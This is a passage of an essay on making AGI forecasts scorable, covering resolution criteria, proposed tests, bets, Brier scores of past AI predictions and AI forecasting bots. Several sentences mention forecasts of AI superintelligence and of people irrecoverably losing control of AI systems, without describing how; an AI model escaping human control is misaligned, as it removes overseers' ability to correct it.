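Metaculus, a website that scores people's probability forecasts, had to write resolution criteria for AGI because its questions must eventually close. The post *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions* quotes one of its rules, under which the question resolves when Metaculus administrators judge that a credible document shows an AI has passed a "long, informed, adversarial Turing test". In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. "Adversarial" here means that the judges and the human participants all know their job is to make the machine lose.

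A system could pass by imitating a person well for a few hours, but many people would deny that it was AGI if it couldn't hold down a job. A system that could do almost any job might fail because it answered too fast or knew too much to seem human, or it might never take the test, since nobody is obliged to run one. The question's author later called the definition out of date and wrote a new question with more thorough criteria, including a two-hour test with images and audio.

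An earlier Metaculus definition of a weaker AGI required the system, among other things, to reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, and to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play. The limit on exams was presumably meant to prevent the system from memorizing answers. But companies train their models on much of the public web, so even a brilliant model could fail on that requirement alone.

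Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure this with tests adapted from psychology rather than with the pass-or-fail imitation game. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory divides human cognition into separate abilities, and psychologists have tests for each. The researchers add up an AI's results on the adapted tests to get an AGI score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

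This makes partial progress visible, and a forecaster can name any threshold in advance. It also lets a gap in one ability disqualify a system. Long-term memory storage, for instance, is worth ten points, so a system without it can't score above 90%, even if its owners have found a way around the gap and it is replacing thousands of accountants. The score could also overstate what a system can do, because a company could train a model for this particular battery until it scored 100%, and employers might find that it still couldn't finish an ordinary project. We can infer a lot from a person's good test scores partly because certain abilities usually go together in people, and nobody has shown that they go together in the same way in machines.

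Legg tries to deal with that problem by including a search for failures in his test. The system must first pass a large suite of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams with full access to it then spend months looking for weak points, and the system counts as minimal AGI only if they find none. Marcus would presumably not accept the result, for the reason he gave. A determined team might also find some trivial weakness in any system, as it would in any person. Hassabis proposed a stricter test, in which a system trained only on what physicists knew in 1911 must work out general relativity. Nearly every human would fail that test, so passing it can't be necessary for human-level cognition.

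### Two rewrites

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried in November 2025 to make Anthropic's existing forecast testable. He inferred from Amodei's description that such a system should be able to automate AI research, remote scientific work within most companies or laboratories, and the great majority of white-collar jobs that can be done remotely. He would count the forecast as clearly false if AI was obviously incapable of any of this by the start of July 2027. He thought insiders at AI companies could judge fairly easily whether AI could automate AI research, but outsiders might have to wait if a company did not release its best system.

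Greenblatt then had to guess the odds Anthropic meant. "We expect" sounded to him like more than 50% and "could" more like 25%, and he settled on 50% for the sake of argument. His own figure was 6%. At 50%, Anthropic scores 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives in time, while Greenblatt scores 0.88 if it does and 0.004 if it doesn't. His rule works well for a clear failure but doesn't cover the middle case, in which AI can do all the AI research but only some of the office work.

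The sentence "AGI could arrive before 2028" fits any outcome, but it can be rewritten around a test based on Legg's outline. An independent body writes 200 tasks that people do at a computer, such as learning an unfamiliar program from its manual, and keeps them secret. It uses only tasks that at least 80% of a random sample of adults complete. A single AI system has to complete as many as the median adult does. Testers with full access to the system then get six months to look for another kind of task that 80% of adults complete and the system fails more than half the time. The system passes if they find none.

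The claim needs separate deadlines for submission and verdict, because a system that appears in December 2027 can't pass six months of testing before 2028. The developer must submit a finished copy to the judges by 31 December 2027, and the judges must give their verdict by the end of 2028. People who expect AGI soon choose two of the judges, sceptics choose two, and those four choose a fifth. The five judges decide by majority vote.

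If no company hands over a system, the question becomes void, but a developer that publicly claims to have AGI and refuses the test counts as a "no" for its own system. Counting every such case as a "no" would punish forecasters for a company's secrecy. Voiding the question every time would let a company erase a forecast that was going badly, which matters when the forecaster works there. Some failures are unavoidable. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. In their own sample of questions that closed within about three months, one became unanswerable because a government shutdown halted the data. A question about AGI would stay open for years, which leaves more time for such problems.

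The question now needs only a probability. Legg gave his 65% for his own wording, and he might well give this question a lower number, because each added condition gives the system another way to fail. If he stands by 65%, he scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12 if the judges say yes and 0.65² = 0.42 if they say no. A sceptic who says 10% scores 0.81 after a yes and 0.01 after a no. Tetlock says people read "could" as anything from 10% to 85%, so the original claim would score anywhere from 0.02 to 0.81 after a yes and from 0.01 to 0.72 after a no.

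### Many small questions instead of one large one

Even a good question about AGI gives only one score, years from now. Tetlock's remedy is to ask a cluster of smaller questions that will resolve sooner. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Tetlock* (2016) records his advice that the grantmaker's staff work out what they would expect to see in the near term if the world were on the path they predict, and forecast that. His sample indicators for AI that disrupts labour markets were new feats like those of the Go program AlphaGo and "driverless Ubers by the end of 2017".

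A Bayesian question cluster is a set of questions whose answers should each change the probability of a larger claim by a calculable amount. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance, or odds of 2 to 3. The forecaster also thinks a certain result next year has a 90% chance if AGI is on course for 2030 and a 30% chance if it isn't. Seeing the result multiplies the odds by three (90/30), to 2 to 1, which raises the probability to 67%. With figures of 90% and 80%, it would rise only to 43%. A good proxy question is therefore one to which the two sides expect different answers.

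Tetlock recommended finding such questions through adversarial collaboration, and gave the arrival date of strong AI as an example of a dispute that needed it. Each side proposes checkable indicators that it thinks it can predict better than its opponents. A side wins by being more accurate on the other side's questions.

Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished its predictions were "more precise, better operationalized" and included intermediate steps. Since they didn't, he wrote a timetable himself. He estimated that for Anthropic to be right, AI would have to complete most two-week engineering tasks inside AI companies by June 2026 and automate research engineering almost fully by December. But Anthropic never agreed to the timetable, so a miss would not count against it. Taylor also writes that as AGI becomes a less useful term, "operationalizing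 predictions is especially important".

In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) replace the phrase "AI is going to change everything" with several dozen dated questions, each with a probability, to provide "a clear basis for disagreement". They give a 90% chance that, by the end of March 2027, AI agents will succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take people eight hours. They give a 65% chance that AI will be able to join a company as a remote employee by the end of 2027, and a 75% chance that there will be a $100 billion company run entirely by AI by the end of 2035.

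Their list also shows a drawback of clusters, which is that the more exact questions may matter less. One of the most exact is whether AI will be able to tell from video if a chess player has broken the touch-move rule, which obliges players to move a piece they have touched. The system must miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations. The answer will matter little to most people. The question about the $100 billion company matters much more, but it requires that the company could dismiss all its human staff with little or no loss of value, which nobody can check unless the company does it.

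In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. This works as a proxy question in that lines of code can be counted, but Greenblatt thinks the count means little. Anthropic's employees reported that AI sped them up by only 20–40%, even though, by his estimate, it probably wrote most of the code they committed. Taylor marked the forecast "false in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines as a measure. He may be right about what matters, but his ruling changes the event after the deadline, which fixed criteria are supposed to prevent. Amodei himself has since called writing all the code and doing a software engineer's whole job "very different things".

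### Bets

A bet commits both sides to numbers even if neither states a probability. At the end of 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks and a deadline of the end of 2027. If a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight by then, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

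Someone who risks an amount *L* to win an amount *W* breaks even when the chance of winning is *L*/(*L* + *W*). For Brundage that is 20,000/22,000, or 91%, so on the money alone he should have accepted only if he thought AI had a better than 91% chance of doing eight of the tasks. Marcus expects to make money if he puts the probability anywhere below 91%. He could think success more likely than not and still take the bet, so we learn almost nothing from his side of it about how sceptical he is. These bounds on what each man believes are loose, because both also got publicity for a good argument.

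Some of the tasks are easier to judge than others. They include writing legal briefs without invented cases and more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, but also Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. Only seven tasks don't require prize-winning quality, so Brundage can't win unless the judges accept that AI has reached at least one of those prize-winning standards. Marcus later predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten by the end of 2025. His sceptical claim now had a specific event and an early deadline, but it still didn't include odds.

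Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, has bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI will write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, using no more than $100,000 of computing each. Besiroglu gets odds of 3 to 1, so he breaks even if the chance of winning is 25%. Ren and Khoja give nearly the same event an 85% chance of happening by the end of 2029 and name Litt as the judge. In another wager, two other people have staked $1,000 on whether Litt will say, on 31 December 2030, that AI has produced any interesting mathematics. They haven't defined "interesting" and don't need to, because the bet is on Litt's answer.

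## How have scored AI forecasts turned out, and what does scoring miss?

The bet on what Daniel Litt will say has four years to run, but many other forecasts that gave numbers or dates for AI can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of them, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI researchers had underestimated it less. Those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they did so only slightly. Todd reckons that anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

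In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, a claim too vague to score. That August he joined a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute and gave numerical forecasts. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd sees none.

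Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster around 2024, and his forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. He also took low benchmark scores too literally. On the curve that scores tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Almost nobody foresaw the progress in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list with a million-dollar prize for each. AI solved one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by late November Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved a second, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%, for a Brier score of 0.86. In the summer of 2026, top human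 and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance of a solution that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). That forecast scores 0.90. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted the advance in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". The phrase sounds like a probability near zero, but Marcus gave no figure to score.

Superforecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts, with questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have come due. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening so early,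 and experts 8.6%. These forecasts score 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better, so both groups did badly and the experts slightly less so. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

Superforecasters' success in geopolitics evidently did not carry over to AI, though over all 38 questions they and the experts were about equally accurate. Superforecasters underrated AI but overrated carbon capture. They expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Individual superforecasters and experts did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

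AI researchers haven't always predicted dates that were too late. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares two surveys that asked them to date the same milestones. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 gave dates that were too early for six milestones and too late for six. The 2022 group gave dates that were too late for nine and too early for none. They predicted that AI would first play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but it had already reached that level in 2019.

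### Optimists who kept score

"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is too strong. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, answered a survey about the coming year. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median answers with what happened.

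| At the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

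Their forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. Todd gave a lower figure about eight months later, for a date a year further off.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey and published a review of her answers. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue, which she forecast at $17 billion. This surprised her, since the usual view is that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate revenue. She traced part of the mistake to the survey, which gave the companies' starting revenue as about $4.5 billion when the true figure may have been $6.4 billion. The same growth rate from the higher base would have given about $24 billion, which was still too low but much closer. If she had predicted only "strong revenue growth", she would have counted the forecast as a success and had no error to investigate.

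The most detailed forecast to come due so far is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Even with numbers, they had some freedom in grading their own work. They got 65% by averaging by category, but averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. They had more freedom with the descriptive passages. For example, the scenario had coding agents taking instructions through the chat programs Slack and Teams. They did not think this had happened much, but judged "the spirit of the prediction" correct.

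Jessica Taylor's forum tally, *2025 in AI predictions*, seems to contradict Todd. Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025 and found 10 false or mostly false, nine because they overestimated AI. The main reason is probably selection, as Taylor acknowledges, because people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to expect a lot.

Taylor gave the vague predictions vague grades. Miles Brundage had written that AI capabilities which "could cause a very serious incident" would apparently arrive in 2025. A capability can exist without anyone using it to cause an incident, so a year without an incident does not refute him, and Taylor graded the prediction "likely false". Only one of the 12 predictions, Aidan McLau's, included a probability. McLau gave a 60% chance that a model in a certain OpenAI series would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. Taylor marked this "false", which repeats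 the *New York Times* journalist's mistake about the health care ruling. McLau's score is 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% but far from the worst possible.

Readers can correct for an error if they know its direction and size. If Todd's rule for company leaders held over longer periods, Demis Hassabis's two to three years until AGI would become two to nine. A superforecaster's timeline would be shortened instead. Both corrections are rough. Todd looked back over only 18 months, so he could not have seen the full error in a promise for "six months" that takes three years to come true. Still, readers can argue about how far to adjust "two to three years", which they can't do with a forecast that something "could" happen.

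### One event and its proxies

AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can build up a calibration record on it. Most events in Tetlock's tournaments, such as the fall of a particular government, could also happen only once, and forecasters earned their records by answering hundreds of questions about them. Using such a record to judge an AGI forecast assumes that skill on one kind of question carries over to another, and the superforecasters' results on AI give a good reason to doubt that. A forecaster's record on AI proxy questions seems more relevant than a record on elections.

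But the outcomes of AI proxy questions tend to be correlated, so several results together provide much less evidence than they would if they were independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks in its survey correlate, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. On the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, the experts assigned the actual outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, those ratios would multiply, and the results would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But if faster general progress caused all four, they amount to little more than one result, which favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

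Forecasters can reduce the problem by mixing different kinds of proxy. In an earlier Metaculus tournament, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the volume of research publications, according to an analysis on Open Philanthropy's website. Cotra's errors on benchmarks and revenue also went in opposite directions. A set of questions that includes revenue, computing power and employment therefore gives more independent evidence than the same number of questions about benchmarks alone.

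Another difficulty is that people can agree about the proxies and disagree about AGI. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, differ largely over how much can be inferred about real work from benchmark scores, so asking them both to forecast next year's scores would not settle their disagreement.

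The 2022 tournament included a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. If he doesn't affirm it, their scores will be almost the same, at 0.0001 and 0.008. If he does, both groups will have scored badly, at 0.98 and 0.83.

### Rare disasters

A yes-or-no question about a naval clash in the South China Sea resolves the same way for a skirmish as for the start of a world war. Nassim Taleb, author of *The Black Swan*, and colleagues made a broader version of this complaint in 2022, calling superforecasting a "masquerade" that tries to assess extreme risks through "sports-like" tournaments. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that assessing extreme risks had never been the aim. The intelligence agencies had wanted better answers to questions they could check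 soon, and chose ones about events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of happening. The three researchers conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested the methods' limits.

Cotra gave a 0.5% chance to people irrecoverably losing control of some population of AI systems by the end of 2026. If the true chance was 5%, her expected Brier score would be worse by (0.05 − 0.005)², or about 0.002, which would be very hard to detect even over many forecasts. Yet a government might reasonably do far more about a 5% risk than about a 0.5% one. Tetlock and colleagues mention logarithmic scoring, which penalizes such misses more severely. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so if people did lose control, it would be 5.3 for a forecast of 0.5% and 3.0 for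 a forecast of 5%. This helps only after the disaster has happened, when a more accurate score may be of little use.

Their better reply is that Taleb needs probabilities too. He wants costly precautions against systemic risks but not against frivolous ones, and telling them apart requires judging how likely each is. Otherwise anybody with a frightening enough story could veto any technology. This is a good argument against refusing to estimate, though it doesn't show that anyone's estimates of rare disasters are accurate. The paper's own hypothetical illustration also supports Taleb more than the paper's tone suggests. With an alarm set to catch half of all real threats, superforecasters would raise a false alarm in 16% of harmless cases, and ordinary forecasters in 31%. With an alarm set to catch 99%, the figures are 90% and 96%, so skill makes little difference when almost no threat can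 be missed.

### Ten years ahead

Most of these AI forecasts came due within about three years, and the 2016 survey was only about seven years old when Alexander graded it. The first difficulty Sempere (2023) lists in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* is that superforecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions that have come due had almost no correlation with their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100, so a good short-term record gives little help in choosing between long-term views. The tournament's next questions come due in 2030.

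Some long-range numbers may not reflect a settled opinion. In the 2016 survey, AI researchers' median answer for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061. For every occupation, which means much the same thing, the median answer was 2138. In Alexander's comparison, the typical predicted date for a milestone was three years later in 2022 than in 2016. Respondents seem to have chosen dates partly because they were a comfortable distance from the present. A date of 2061 can be scored in principle, but if a change of wording can move it by 77 years, it deserves little more trust than "in the coming decades".

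### Forecasts that change the future

A forecast can lead people to prevent what it predicts. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". It also called bringing about such a slowdown incredibly urgent. If it persuades AI companies to slow down, 2027 will end without the predicted AI, but the forecast will not have been wrong, because its condition was not met.

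METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published estimates implying that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They reported the miss and changed their forecast.

Their condition is legitimate, because nobody can sensibly forecast technology without assuming something about policy. To keep it from becoming an excuse for a wrong forecast, they would have to define it before the deadline and let someone else judge whether it was met. For example, a "substantial deliberate slowdown" might mean that the three leading companies publicly agree to stop training more capable models for at least six months, and do stop. A chip shortage would not count, nor would a product delay that a company later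 described as caution.

Forecasters can also give a probability for the condition. Suppose someone puts the chance of such AI in 2027 at 70% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown at 20%. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 58%. A judge can score the 58% and the 20% even if a campaign for a pause succeeds and the companies slow down.

### Cheap numbers

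Numeric forecasts have been scarce partly because good ones were expensive. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander described asking an AI forecasting system how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system answered 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks.

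By November, Alexander was writing that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment had already disputed the July version of this claim. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch objects that nobody has had AI systems and superforecasters answer the same questions at the same time. The main comparison comes from the ForecastBench benchmark, whose superforecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the dispute, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges the same weakness. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that one earlier model's answers correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. If newer systems also rely on market prices, they will be least useful for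 pundits' claims that no market covers.

Metaculus has since held a contest in which professional forecasters and bots answered the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within what chance could produce. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Hatch does not count Metaculus professionals as superforecasters. But someone who only wants a competent number to compare with a columnist's "could" doesn't need to know which group is slightly ahead.

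These systems deserve the least trust when they forecast AI progress. Their probability of a Millennium problem being solved in 2026 was as bad as the humans'. When Alexander asked two of them about a verified treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, they gave 1% and 2.2%, and he decided that the question was probably outside their competence. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that decision makers can do little with a probability unless they know what would raise or lower it. AI systems may help with that too, because people can question them at length.

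Tetlock's challenge to famous pundits needed paid superforecasters to give a competing probability for each claim. An AI system can now do this for a few dollars, once someone has defined the event and set the deadline. But it can't find out what odds the pundit had in mind, and a pundit who won't give them will still have no track record.
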